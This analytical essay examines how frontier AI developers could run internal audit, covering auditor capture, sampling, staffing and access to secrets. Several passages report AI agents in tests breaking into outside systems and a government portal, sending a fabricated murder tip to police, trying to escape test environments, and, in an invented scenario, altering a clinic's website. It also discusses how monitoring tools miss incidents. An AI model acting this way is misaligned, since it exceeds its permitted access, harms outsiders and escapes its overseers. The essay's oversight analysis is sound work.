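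The standards partly support this idea. A chief audit executive should normally tell senior management about private discussions with the board, but not when they concern misconduct by a senior manager. Schuett concedes that internal audit does not typically receive such reports, and the role has some practical problems. On a team of six, a description of the problem may be enough to identify the engineer who reported it. The engineer may also want to know whether to hire a lawyer or go to a regulator. Schuett suggests that auditors could advise on such steps, but they work for the company the engineer may be about to accuse.

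If the chief audit executive runs the whistleblowing channel, someone else has to assess it. Internal audit probably works best as one of several places where whistleblowers can report concerns, including at least one outside the company.

### The cost in time

Senior researchers may see an audit as another meeting with people who don't understand the work. Schuett expects resistance, particularly from people who fear personal liability for mistakes. Audits could also delay launches. OpenAI spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and refinement before releasing GPT-4. Schuett thinks auditors would plausibly have found flaws in some of its methods, and that correcting them could have added weeks or months.

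Schuett replies that the delay would have been good for society and perhaps for OpenAI, because rushed releases are expensive. Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value after Google's chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. This is a weak example, since an auditor would not normally examine the risk of a wrong answer in a demonstration, and share prices often recover.

In autumn 2026 OpenAI was ready to replace a model that was less than a month old, so an audit lasting several weeks could not fit between two launches. Auditors can instead examine the process that all the models go through, either between launches or alongside them. They would delay a release only if they found something serious enough for the board to intervene.

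### Capture by management

A more serious objection is that auditors may come to serve the executives they are supposed to examine. Roussy (2013), in *Internal auditors' roles*, interviewed 42 experienced internal auditors in Quebec's public administration. They saw their main duty as serving the organisation and its top manager, whom they put ahead of the members of the audit committee. Their role was partly to help, by giving guidance and supporting the organisation's performance, and partly to protect the top manager, by acting as a shield and keeping secrets. They kept a looser form of independence, which Roussy calls "grey independence".

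Roussy and Rodrigue (2018), in *Internal Audit*, studied what internal auditors tell their audit committees. They interviewed chief audit executives and experienced auditors, and analysed one organisation's documents. In their yearly reports to the committee, the chief audit executives gave a flattering picture of their own teams and, more importantly, of management. Roussy and Rodrigue concluded that these executives teamed up with managers instead of monitoring them. A board may be worse off with auditors like these than with none, because their approval gives directors more confidence in a flattering report.

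Interviews can show how capture happens, but not how often. Quebec's public bodies may also be more prone to capture than listed companies. In the IIA Research Foundation's survey, boards or their committees appointed only 49% of chief audit executives in the public sector, compared with 65% overall.

Surveys give a rough idea of how common the pressure is. The IIA Research Foundation asked about 10,000 auditors whether anyone had ever directed them to suppress or significantly change a valid finding. Of these, 23% said yes and another 11% preferred not to answer. Among chief audit executives, 29% said yes.

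Larry Rittenberg and Patricia Miller got a much higher figure from about 500 chief audit executives in North America. Nearly 55% had been ordered to omit or modify an important finding, according to the Wisconsin School of Business' *Internal Auditors Face Intense Political Pressures to Influence Findings* (2015). The Foundation says its own results corroborate this, but 29% is well below 55%. The surveys differed in wording and in whom they reached. Either figure suggests that a chief audit executive has a real chance of receiving such an order at some point.

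In the North American survey, 49% had also been told to stay out of high-risk areas. That should worry a board more than deleted findings, which may survive in earlier drafts, because an audit that never took place leaves nothing to discover. Nearly 32% had been told to work in a low-risk area so that an executive could investigate or retaliate against somebody. In a power struggle like the one at OpenAI, each side might be tempted to use the auditors this way.

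Schuett accepts that capture is a constant problem and recommends outside assessors to complement internal audit. Directors can also use their private meetings with the chief audit executive to ask which audits anyone has discouraged and which documents arrived late.

### The people who do the work

An independent auditor may still be unable to see what is wrong with an evaluation. Schuett thinks the value of internal audit depends mainly on whether individuals are able and willing to find bad practices, and sees few candidates who know both AI and auditing. Schuett therefore proposes hiring some auditors and teaching them about AI, and hiring some AI governance experts and teaching them to audit. AI tools could help both groups.

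This plan is reasonable, but it will take time, and a weak team could do harm in the meantime. Directors who hear that "internal audit has reviewed the evaluations" may not ask whether the reviewers understood them.

### When a founder controls the board

Every protection described so far relies on a board that wants the truth and can act on it. At a company where the founder holds most of the votes, the board may be unable to act. The auditor relies on the directors for protection from the chief executive, but the directors owe their seats to the founder, who may also be the chief executive. An auditor who follows every reporting rule could therefore still be reporting, through the board, to the person being audited.

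Even boards can press auditors to change their findings. When the IIA Research Foundation asked chief audit executives where this pressure came from, 87% of those who responded named the chief executive, the chief financial officer or operations managers, while 18% named the board or audit committee.

If the governing structure does not support independence, the Institute of Internal Auditors requires the chief audit executive to document the reasons and any safeguards that might help. This remedy is modest because a founder can read the document without changing anything.

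Internal audit still has some value in such a company. Founders are principals too, with thousands of employees who may hide bad news from them. An auditor can tell a founder whether staff are skipping safety tests, but is far less useful when the founder wants to skip them.

A company could reduce this weakness by limiting the founder's power over some decisions. For example, it could require that any dismissal of the chief audit executive be approved by directors whom the founder cannot remove. An outside body can choose such directors, as Anthropic's trust does. The company could also commit to telling its regulator why a chief audit executive left. These measures would make it harder to dismiss an auditor quietly, though they would not give the board control of the company.

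### What experts thought in 2023

*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) surveyed experts on 50 practices that leading AI developers might adopt, including internal audit. Of the 92 people invited from developers, universities and civil society, 51 replied. The statement on internal audit described its corporate-governance meaning, so respondents were judging that meaning rather than a looser one.

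Of the 51 respondents, 86.3% agreed that developers should have an internal audit team, including 51% who strongly agreed, and 5.9% disagreed. This level of support was about average, as the other practices received 85.2% agreement on average. On a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), internal audit scored 1.29 and ranked 36th of 50, while having third parties audit models before release scored 1.80. One respondent suggested adding the three lines of defence to the list of practices.

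Employees of AI developers supported internal audit less than other respondents did, with an average score of 1.12 against 1.55, although they viewed the 50 practices as a whole more favourably than academics and civil society did. The groups were small, and the difference on internal audit was not statistically significant.

Schuett and colleagues concluded that developers should seriously consider setting up an internal audit function. Their survey is fair evidence that specialists in AI safety and governance liked the idea in 2023, but agreeing committed respondents to nothing, and the statements left out details that might have divided them. The researchers also did not ask for reasons, so the lower score among developers' staff could come from knowing how an audit would go in their companies, or simply from not wanting one.

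## How an audit of an AI developer is planned and carried out

Internal auditors work in a cycle. They list everything in the company they could examine, rank it by risk and ask the board to approve a plan covering the most important items. For each audit on the plan they set criteria, gather evidence, report what they find and later check whether managers have fixed it. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes how this cycle could run at a frontier developer. Its sample documents are invented, so they illustrate the method rather than any company's actual risks.

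### From a list of risks to an audit plan

The auditors begin with the company's strategy, safety framework and risk register, and rate each risk by likelihood and impact. In the sample register, a foreign state stealing a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) scores 15, a test missing a dangerous ability scores 10, and employees misusing an unreleased model scores 8. Auditors focus most on residual risk, which is the risk that remains after the company's controls are applied. A severe risk with strong controls may need less attention than a moderate one with no controls.

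Many companies score each risk's likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiply the two, which can rank a catastrophe below a nuisance. A disaster that is very unlikely (1) and as bad as possible (5) scores 5, while a nuisance that is likely (4) and mild (2) scores 8. A chief audit executive at an AI developer would do better to consider the worst outcomes separately, whatever their scores.

The auditors next compile the *audit universe*, an inventory of every team, process and system they could examine. Gomez and colleagues suggest tracing how each risk could turn into harm and listing the controls along the way. For the risk that a criminal uses a model for a cyberattack, the controls include the test of the model's hacking ability, the launch decision, the filter on the model's answers, the monitoring of customers and the incident response team. Each of these could have its own audit.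 The incident response team would also have to respond if a model were stolen, so an audit of its work covers more than one risk.

Managers write the risk register, so a risk they have overlooked will not be in it. The register for the coding model had no entry for misuse spread over a long task. Auditors therefore need other sources, such as incidents at other companies and conversations with junior staff.

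The chief audit executive turns the ranking into a plan, which the board or one of its committees approves. The sample plan allots 100 days of work to the hacking tests, 100 to the filter and 80 to incident response, in successive quarters. Directors should also see what the plan leaves out, because by approving it they agree to go without assurance on those areas.

Each audit then needs criteria that auditors can check against records, such as whether staff opened every alert within three days. Managers can argue for weeks about a vague criterion, such as whether incident response is "good". The auditors test the control's design and operation, then write up each fault with its likely impact, a recommendation, the managers' reply, a due date and an owner. In one sample finding, the company had deleted the conversations around an incident before investigators could read them. The auditors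 recommend keeping such records for longer, perhaps 90 days, and will close the finding only after they see evidence of the change.

Earlier guidance on auditing AI inside companies dealt with one system at a time. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) proposed a procedure with five stages: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. A team inside the company works out what a system is for and whom it could harm, maps the people involved, collects documents, tests the system and weighs the results before release. Much of this would still be useful in an audit of a single model, but the procedure starts after someone has picked a system, so it gives a board little help in deciding whether to audit a model or the incident response team.

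### Model, system and governance audits

Gomez and colleagues divide audits of a frontier developer into three levels, depending on whether the auditors examine the model, the systems around it or how people make decisions about it.

At the model level, auditors check whether the tests for dangerous abilities reflect what the model can do, and whether its filters withstand determined attempts to bypass them. One simple test is to compare the digital fingerprint of the model the evaluators tested with that of the model customers are using, because a mismatch means the safety results describe a different model.

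Findings from model audits become outdated fastest, because attackers keep inventing new methods and the developer keeps changing the model. These audits also cost the most, need scarce specialists and can delay a release. They do not test whether a thief could copy the weights and run the model without the developer's safeguards.

System-level audits cover logging, monitoring, incident response and access to the model's weights. Auditors can borrow methods from ordinary IT and security audits, and their findings stay valid longer because infrastructure changes more slowly than attackers' techniques. Such an audit could establish whether the company would notice and stop a jailbreak (a prompt that gets round a model's safeguards), but not how often jailbreaks succeed or whether the company should have released the model.

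In a governance-level audit, auditors check whether the right people make decisions with the right information. They read board minutes, interview staff and look for launches that went ahead despite an unresolved safety objection. They can also look for releases that the safety framework stopped or changed. If they find none in three years of records, either nothing dangerous came up or the framework does not constrain releases.

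Governance audits are the cheapest kind, and Gomez and colleagues expect the findings from these audits to stay valid the longest, because companies seldom change who makes which decisions. That seems optimistic given that, in 2026, OpenAI reorganised its safety teams and began rewriting its safety framework, and Anthropic revised its own framework several times.

Good governance documents can also hide technical failures. In 2017, the credit-reporting company Equifax had risk registers and incident policies, but its staff left known software flaws unpatched, and attackers exploited them.

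The coding model could have passed two of these audits. A governance audit would have found the right executive's signature on the launch, and a system audit might have found the logs complete. Auditors would have had to test the finished product, with its three-day memory, to discover that the filter missed divided attacks. But they could not have learned from that test alone why nobody had run it earlier, which was a question of who was responsible for it. Gomez and colleagues conclude that combining the levels gives the most durable assurance, at the highest total cost.

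### How often to audit

Auditors must decide how often to revise the plan as well as how often to return to each area. The professional standards require a new risk assessment at least once a year, and the accompanying guidance recommends a review every quarter. Revising the plan mostly takes the chief audit executive's time, so Gomez and colleagues regard an annual plan with periodic updates as the minimum for a frontier developer. They point to how quickly the risk of AI-enabled cyberattacks changed in 2025. In August, Anthropic reported attacks in which people still closely directed its model. By November, it had disclosed a state-sponsored campaign in which AI did 80–90% of the work.

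In most industries, auditors review high-risk areas about once a year, moderate-risk ones every 12 to 24 months and low-risk ones every two or three years. An annual audit is probably enough for board oversight and stable infrastructure, but it is too infrequent for the models themselves. Gomez and colleagues put the gap between major releases at roughly 110 days, and OpenAI's gap was under a month in autumn 2026.

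Auditing an area every quarter or half-year would keep findings more current, but this is rare even in high-risk industries. A formal audit often takes several weeks, and at an AI developer it would take time from the people who run the safety tests. Gomez and colleagues would use repeated audits selectively, for instance after a serious incident, to check whether the fixes hold over several rounds.

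An ad hoc review examines something the auditors did not plan for, such as a launch without the required safety approval. It can be done in six to eight weeks. The Global Fund, which finances programmes against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, uses such rapid reviews. The auditors give only limited assurance, and they may arrive while the team is still dealing with the emergency. They can explain why the response failed, but they finish too late to correct it.

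In a continuous audit, software tests a control all the time. For example, a program could compare every new release with the list of completed safety reviews and alert the auditors if a review was missing. Staff would not have to answer repeated requests for documents. However, the company has to build and maintain the software, and the auditors end up holding large amounts of sensitive data. Gomez and colleagues consider this the least mature option and recommend it mainly for system-level controls.

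Continuous audit differs from monitoring by management, though the two are easy to confuse. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that detects when a model aggressively tries to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gains internet access. The classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. It is a management control. The auditors' software would check whether the classifier was running during every test and whether anyone responded to its alerts.

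### AI tools and who audits them

AI developers keep transcripts of what their models write and do in tests, and there are far too many for people to read. Auditors will need AI tools to search them, but these tools can miss things.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company used an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which the company believed Claude could have reached the internet. The search found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to outsiders' systems. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic discovered that the search had missed a set of transcripts, which contained a fourth incident. The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. It found the same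 four incidents and no others as serious.

A search tool can fail because it misclassifies a transcript or never receives it. Missing transcripts seem to have caused the fourth incident, so a more accurate tool would not have helped. Auditors can catch this problem by comparing the number of transcripts searched with a separate count of the tests the company ran.

Auditors also have to find out how good the tool's judgement is. Gomez and colleagues, citing earlier work by Minkkinen and others, warn of an "infinite regress", because an automated audit tool needs oversight too, and if another tool provides it, that one also has to be checked. Auditors can stop the regress with a check that people can do themselves. They might hide 50 invented incidents among the transcripts and count how many the tool finds. If it finds 44, they know it misses roughly one in eight incidents of that kind. People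 should also read some of the transcripts that the tool cleared.

If a developer uses its own model to review transcripts, that model may miss the same kinds of errors that the model under review makes. For example, it may pass a transcript in which the model under review submitted a form it shouldn't have. A model from another company might catch the error, but the developer may not want to send secret transcripts to a competitor. It could instead run an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on its own computers.

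### Two incidents that outsiders heard about late

An audit of incident reporting should check how soon affected parties learn of an incident. In two incidents from 2026, a developer's model took actions on a public body's website, and the public body learned of this almost three months later.

On 18 July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a made-up tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website during an automated test. The tip went to spam and no detective saw it. Anthropic discovered it on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* reported that the company found the tip in a review of transcripts it had begun in July after OpenAI's Hugging Face incident.

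The other incident involved an OpenAI agent that broke into a government portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. The breach occurred on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August, after a review of billions of test and training runs. At 2.42 am on 10 September, OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for security tips from the public. Agency staff saw the email the following afternoon and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office heard nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

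The total delays were almost the same, at 81 days for Anthropic in Philadelphia and 83 for OpenAI in Australia. Anthropic took 72 days to find the tip and nine to report it. OpenAI took at most 54 days to find the breach and at least 29 to report it. An auditor who looked only at the totals would miss that Anthropic's main problem was detection, while OpenAI also had a serious problem with notification.

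OpenAI said it had spent the time between discovery and notification "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. In its published governance framework, OpenAI commits to working out whether the law requires a report or whether other outreach is advisable, and to meeting any legal deadlines. The framework sets no deadline of its own for telling outsiders that a model has entered their systems, so staff could take a month to do so and still follow it exactly.

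How a company classifies an incident can also affect how it is reported, although an affected outsider has the same need to know in either case. OpenAI handled the Hugging Face breach as a security incident, which has an established response procedure, but treated a separate episode involving a wiki as misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions). The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* reports that OpenAI saw no clear standard for reporting misalignment.

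Companies and outsiders may also disagree about severity. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of its cases as minimal, whereas Philadelphia's police called the delay unacceptable. In *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*, Ghaffary reported that on the day Anthropic published its report, US officials said AI companies now had to notify affected parties. A Federal Trade Commission spokesman said companies must disclose incidents "immediately", according to Geo News' *Anthropic discloses fake murder tip to police among new rogue AI incidents* (2026). An auditor would still have to ask whether "immediately" is counted from the first suspicion or from the end of the investigation.

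### Setting the criteria for an audit of incident reporting

Suppose the chief audit executive of Tolland, an invented AI developer, reads about these cases in October and proposes adding an audit of incident detection and reporting to the plan. The audit committee approves 80 days of work. The auditors will ask whether Tolland finds out when its models affect outsiders and whether it tells them in time. The audit will cover January to September.

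Tolland's policy requires staff to review every alert within three days and to notify outsiders "when appropriate". The auditors can test the first rule as it stands, but the second is too vague to test. They therefore draft four more criteria and discuss them with managers and the audit committee before gathering any evidence, so that nobody can dispute the standard after seeing the results.

| Criterion for Tolland | Problem in the 2026 cases |
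|---|---|
| Staff search the records of every test that could reach the internet within seven days | Anthropic found the false tip after 72 days |
| Any unwanted action on an outsider's system starts the same clock, whatever staff call it | OpenAI handled security incidents and misalignment differently |
| Tolland tells the outsider within 72 hours of having good reason to suspect an incident, and sends details later | Anthropic took nine days and OpenAI at least 29 |
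| The notice reaches someone who can act on it, and that person confirms receipt | OpenAI's email went to a public inbox |

The deadlines are Tolland's own choice, since the two cases don't show how many days would be right. The auditors will measure past notices against the 72-hour deadline. It would be unfair to blame employees for missing a deadline that did not exist at the time, so the auditors will report slow notices as a fault in the policy.

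They find two design faults just by reading that policy. It sets no time limit on validating an incident, so Tolland could repeat OpenAI's delay without breaking a rule. The automatic alerts cover only cybersecurity tests, so a model that submitted a false police tip during any other kind of test would not trigger one.

### What a sample of 60 can show

The auditors next test whether staff follow the three-day rule. Staff closed 1,200 alerts during the period. The auditors copy the full list before announcing which records they want, then pick 60 at random. They check the dates and read each transcript to see whether the reviewer was right to close the alert.

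Suppose they find nothing wrong. If staff had mishandled a fraction *p* of all alerts, the chance of drawing 60 good ones would be (1 − *p*)^60. The auditors want to know how large *p* could be before a clean sample became implausible, and the usual convention is to draw that line at a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)^60 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049

If a sample of 60 out of 1,200 alerts contains no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 4.9%, so staff could still have mishandled about 58 of the 1,200. For a sample of *n* items with no failures, the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3 divided by *n*.

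Now suppose that one of the 60 is wrong. In a test, a model sent an objection to a town's planning office, and the reviewer closed the alert as "test finished". The auditors now need the value of *p* at which the chance of drawing no more than one failure is 5%:

(1 − *p*)^60 + 60*p*(1 − *p*)^59 = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.077

One failure raises the upper bound from 4.9% to 7.7%, or about 92 alerts. The reason for the failure is more useful to Tolland than the new percentage, so the auditors look up every alert that staff closed as "test finished". They find 14. Three of those alerts affected outsiders who never heard about it.

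### Rare and hidden failures

A bound of 4.9% may be good enough if a failure means that someone opened an alert a day late, but it is useless if a failure could be catastrophic. If one alert in 1,000 involved such a failure, a random sample of 60 would have only about a 6% chance of including it. To bring the upper bound down to 0.1%, the auditors would need almost 3,000 clean items. Tolland has fewer alerts than that, so they would have to read them all.

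Anthropic's search found four serious incidents in about 481 million transcripts, so a random sample of 60 would have had roughly a one in two million chance of including any of them. All four took place in tests that the same outside partner had built, with the same mistake in the setup. Auditors looking for rare failures should therefore start where something unusual is happening, such as in a new contractor's tests.

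The formula does not account for hidden failures because it assumes that every failure is on the list. If an employee never records an incident, the auditors could read all 1,200 alerts without finding it. To find such incidents, they need records that the incident team does not control. At Tolland, network logs show that 9,000 tests contacted outside addresses, but the incident team searched transcripts from only 8,660. The other 340 ran on a contractor's platform that never sent its transcripts to Tolland.

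The auditors obtain the missing transcripts, search them with an AI tool and read everything it flags. They find that in May an agent changed the opening hours on a clinic's website. They tell the responsible executive and the chair of the audit committee the same day. Tolland's managers contact the clinic, because the auditors could not assess the response afterwards if they had run it themselves. Someone able to alter the network logs as well could still have hidden an incident from this check.

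### From the findings to the repairs

Tolland notified outsiders of seven incidents during the period, few enough for the auditors to examine all of them rather than a sample. Four notices went out within 72 hours, and the others took 5, 11 and 26 days. In the slowest case, the security team was waiting for the lawyers to approve the wording, while the lawyers were waiting for the security team to finish its investigation.

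The auditors also stage an incident, with the agreement of the audit committee's chair and one executive. They feed the monitoring system a fabricated transcript in which a model enters a supplier's server, and the supplier agrees to record when Tolland contacts it. Staff spot the transcript after two days but take another six to contact the supplier. Because serious incidents are rare, a drill may be the best evidence of how staff would respond to one.

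In the report, the auditors give reasonable assurance that staff review recorded alerts on time, but not that they always close them correctly. The auditors cannot give assurance that Tolland detects incidents, because it was not searching almost 4% of the tests that contacted outside systems. The head of security accepts this finding and promises to connect the contractor's platform by the end of January.

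Tolland's general counsel objects to the 72-hour deadline because an early notice may be wrong and could alarm a government over nothing. The concern is reasonable, but Services Australia still had to confirm the flaw itself after OpenAI's four weeks of checking. Tolland can also state in an early notice which facts are uncertain. The auditors cannot impose the deadline, so they put both views to the audit committee, which asks management to adopt the deadline.

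In April the auditors return to check the repairs. Engineers have marked the contractor's platform as connected, but the auditors compare the network logs with the searched transcripts again before closing the finding. This time the logs and transcripts match in every test. It is harder to check whether staff meet the new deadline, because Tolland has had only one real incident since adopting it. Staff met the deadline in that incident and in a second drill, but with only two attempts, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is still 78%. The auditors record that Tolland has fixed the policy, but the bound is still high, so they add another drill to next year's plan.

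## Who does the auditing and what they are allowed to see

Tolland's auditors found the missing transcripts because they had access to the network logs and knew how to read them. A real developer would have to decide whether to employ people with these skills or hire them from outside, and how much secret material to show them. Each decision affects the other, because a developer may let an employee read records that it would never send to an accounting firm.

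### Three ways to staff the function

An in-house audit function consists of the company's own employees, led by the chief audit executive. In an outsourced function, an outside firm supplies most or all of the auditors, and the company keeps only someone to liaise with them. In a co-sourced function, the company employs a chief audit executive and a core team, who choose the audits and report to the board, and it hires outside specialists for particular jobs.

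Gomez and colleagues rate the three arrangements on four points. "High" is always good, so a high rating for cost means good value.

| | In-house | Co-sourced | Outsourced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence and credibility | Medium | High | High |
| Expertise | Medium | High | Medium |
| Protection of secrets | High | Medium | Low |
| Cost and flexibility | Medium | High | Medium |

These ratings are the researchers' judgement, not measurements, so the reasons behind them matter more than the grades.

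In-house auditors get to know the company, can check whether fixes last, and work within its existing security controls. They take time to recruit, and the company pays their salaries even when it needs them less, but it can move them to an urgent audit at short notice. Their main weakness is credibility, since outsiders may suspect the company of judging itself too leniently.

An outside firm can start quickly, has established methods and knows how other companies handle the same problems. Gomez and colleagues cite surveys in which people put more trust in external assurance. But a firm that also sells consulting or software to the company has a reason to please the company's executives. Any outside firm also knows less about the company's systems and habits, so it may struggle to tell whether staff actually follow a procedure. Secrecy is the biggest difficulty for an AI developer, which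 must either send sensitive material outside or accept a shallow audit.

### The coordination problem in co-sourcing

Gomez and colleagues favour co-sourcing, in which the company keeps an internal chief audit executive who can bring in specialists. They acknowledge that this requires a clear division of work, but coordination is not among the four points they rate, so their table omits co-sourcing's main drawback.

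Suppose Tolland audits how well it protects its model weights. Its own auditors review how staff get permission to copy the weights, and a hired security firm tries to break in. An outside contractor also has accounts on Tolland's servers. The in-house auditors expect the security firm to test these accounts, while the security firm considers them a permissions matter for the in-house auditors, so nobody examines them. The restaurant chain had the same problem with its fridges, but at Tolland it is within the third line.

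The chief audit executive can reduce this risk by listing every question before the audit starts and assigning each to one person. The list should also name who will check the fixes, because the specialists will be working for another client by then.

It is harder to make sure that someone at Tolland can judge the specialists' work. If the security firm tries four kinds of attack and reports that the weights are safe, the chief audit executive needs to know whether a serious attacker would have tried a fifth. Without a technical person on the core team, Tolland would depend on outsiders for that judgement but still be responsible for it.

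Co-sourcing also involves a trade-off between credibility and secrecy. Gomez and colleagues suggest that a company could reserve its most sensitive material for its own auditors, or for the chief audit executive alone, and have the outside specialists work from validated answers and checklists. METR worked mainly from such answers when it reviewed an Anthropic report on sabotage risk. This arrangement protects secrets, but the specialists depend on what insiders tell them, so their review adds less credibility.

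Co-sourcing still looks like the best starting point for a frontier developer, because it gives the board a permanent head of audit without requiring the company to employ every kind of expert. It works only if the core team is strong enough to direct the specialists and question their results.

### How Monzo brought its auditors in-house

Monzo, a British app-based bank, changed its internal audit arrangements as it grew. In February 2018 it had 591,000 customers, and the accounting firm Grant Thornton provided its internal audit, according to its *Pillar 3 Disclosures* (2018), a risk report that banks must publish. Two years later it had a new internal audit function and charter, and its audit committee had appointed new internal auditors, according to its *Group Annual Report 2020* (2020).

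By early 2021 Monzo employed a head of internal audit, but the rest of the team came from KPMG. Monzo's *Group Annual Report 2021* (2021) sets out a plan to bring half the team in-house within 12 months and all of it by the 2023 financial year, provided the expected benefits appeared. A year later half the auditors were employees, though under an interim head, according to the *Group Annual Report 2022* (2022). The bank still intended to complete the move. Gomez and colleagues describe the function as largely in-house by 2024.

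Even the plan for a "full in-house model" included money for outside experts who would not be economical to hire as staff. In-house and co-sourced audit therefore differ by degree, and a company can move gradually between them.

Bringing auditors in-house can also give them a financial interest in the company. Monzo awards share options to every employee to align their interests with the bank's. At an AI developer with the same policy, auditors could lose money if their findings delayed a valuable launch. An outside firm would not have that problem, but it would want the company to renew its contract.

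Monzo's history does not show which arrangement works best. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), a British regulator, later fined the bank £21.1 million over its controls against financial crime. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2025) covers October 2018 to June 2022. For part of that time, customers could open an account with Buckingham Palace as their address. Outside firms did much or all of the bank's internal audit in some of those years.

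The FCA blames mistaken assumptions about customers and about how well Monzo monitored their transactions. The bank's compliance reports recorded in 2018 and 2019 that it did not ask customers how they planned to use their accounts, but it had still not started collecting this information by early August 2020. Employing more internal auditors would not necessarily have made the bank act on this known problem.

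An AI developer would also find it harder to start with a fully outsourced audit team, as Monzo did. Large accounting firms have many people who can audit a bank, but far fewer who understand frontier models. A developer also has more to lose by sharing its secrets, since it cannot recover model weights once someone has copied them. Monzo's 2022 arrangement, a core team of employees with outside help, would suit a developer better.

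Monzo's customer numbers grew almost tenfold in the four years it took to bring half the audit team in-house. An AI developer that grew as fast and took as long to bring auditors in-house would have changed completely before they had learned how it worked.

### The shortage of people who know both fields

Gomez and colleagues give no figures for the shortage of people who know both auditing and frontier AI, but the shortage is plausible because each skill takes years to acquire and few careers have required both. If a developer recruits from both fields, as Schuett proposes, recruits from each field will need to learn about the other.

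Experienced auditors already know how to set criteria, choose a sample and defend a finding when an executive disputes it. They would be familiar with access rights, logging and incident response, but weakest on model evaluations. Suppose testers report that a model failed 48 of 50 hacking tasks. An auditor with a few months' training in AI could confirm that they had run all 50, but would need more experience to notice that the model failed because the testers had not given it a way to run code.

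An AI specialist would probably spot the missing tool, but would have to learn to work like an auditor. A researcher who finds an interesting weakness may want to spend a month exploring it or start fixing it, whereas an auditor has to gather enough evidence for a conclusion and then leave the repair to management. Developers have an advantage in recruiting AI specialists because they already attract strong technical staff.

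Audit methods are probably quicker to learn than frontier model evaluation. A developer could therefore train auditors to examine its governance and security, and hire AI specialists to audit its models. Pairing an auditor with a specialist on a model audit would cost more, but each could catch problems the other missed.

### Hiring from the safety team

The company's own safety team is the easiest place to find AI specialists, but recruiting auditors from it creates a conflict of interest. Suppose Tolland's internal audit team recruits the researcher who designed the company's hacking tests. If those tests miss attacks that a criminal has divided into small jobs, the researcher would have to report their own embarrassing mistake to the board. Even an honest researcher might not find the fault, because someone who overlooked divided attacks when designing the tests could easily overlook them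 again.

The 12-month ban on auditing one's former work, known as a cooling-off period, reduces this conflict. Other people may have changed the tests by the time the ban ends, so the researcher has less of their own work to defend.

The drawback is that Tolland can't use the researcher's knowledge where it is most valuable. In the meantime, the researcher could audit the company's tests for biological weapons risks, while an outside specialist examined the hacking tests. The researcher could still explain how those tests worked to the specialist, as any member of the evaluation team could, but would have no say in the conclusion.

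Cooling-off periods are less effective against loyalty to a former team. An auditor who hopes to return to the safety team in two years has a reason to treat it leniently. Tolland could require another waiting period before auditors move back, or recruit only people who intend to stay in audit.

Auditors can lose their independence if they review their own past work or if they grow too close, over time, to the people they examine. Monzo's *Internal Audit Charter* (2025) bars the bank's auditors from assessing their past responsibilities. It also requires the audit committee to discuss the chief auditor's independence every year once that person has served more than seven years.

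### Four kinds of evidence

Gomez and colleagues divide the evidence auditors might need into structural, procedural, operational and technical information. Suppose Tolland requires two people to approve every copy of a model's weights, and the auditors want to know whether this control works.

Structural information, such as organisation charts, policies and board minutes, shows how a company intends to govern itself. At Tolland, it includes the two-person rule and the name of the executive responsible for it. The auditors would need this information to plan their work properly and to conclude that the right people were in charge. Gomez and colleagues consider it the clearest case for unrestricted access because little of it would help an attacker. With this information alone, however, the auditors could report only what Tolland meant to do.

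Procedural information, such as instructions, system documentation and test methods, explains how staff and systems should carry out a policy. Tolland's documentation shows that a nightly backup copies the weights without anyone's approval. If Tolland withheld the documentation, the auditors could not conclude that the control was well designed. Tolland has reason to be careful with it, because a thief who read it could use the same gap.

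Auditors can sometimes reach a useful conclusion from procedural information alone. METR, for example, did not have access to the weights of one OpenAI model but still made recommendations on how the company tested whether someone could retrain the model for dangerous purposes. Such a review assesses the method but does not check whether staff carried it out properly.

Operational information shows what people do in practice. It comes from interviews, demonstrations, incident records and internal messages. At Tolland, engineers on the night shift admit that they approve each other's requests without reading them. The auditors need this kind of evidence before they can conclude that staff follow the procedure as intended. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Boeing's 737 MAX, where audits found that staff systematically failed to follow written procedures. Managers may resist sharing operational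 records for reasons unrelated to security, since old messages can show who ignored a warning.

Technical information includes model weights, evaluation results, server logs and system settings. Tolland's logs list 212 copies of the weights made in a year, nine of them with only one approval. Without the logs, the auditors would have to trust the engineers' account. Gomez and colleagues conclude that withholding technical information makes assurance about a model impossible and seriously weakens assurance about the surrounding systems.

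Weights and logs carry very different risks, though Gomez and colleagues put both in a single category, the most dangerous to share. Someone who steals the weights has the model, while the record of who copied them would give a thief names and dates, which could help with a later attack but are far less valuable.

Auditors can also check many facts about the weights without receiving them. For example, they could watch an engineer compute the fingerprints of the tested and released models, then compare the two. A company that refuses to share any "technical information" is probably withholding much more than its security requires.

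### Protecting secrets during an audit

The professional standards call for unrestricted access, but a company can give its audit team that access without showing everything to every auditor. Under the tiered system Gomez and colleagues describe, general auditors can read policies, governance documents, and personnel and finance records on the company's ordinary systems. Only technical evaluators can see model weights, detailed records of attacks on the models, and the results of tests for dangerous abilities.

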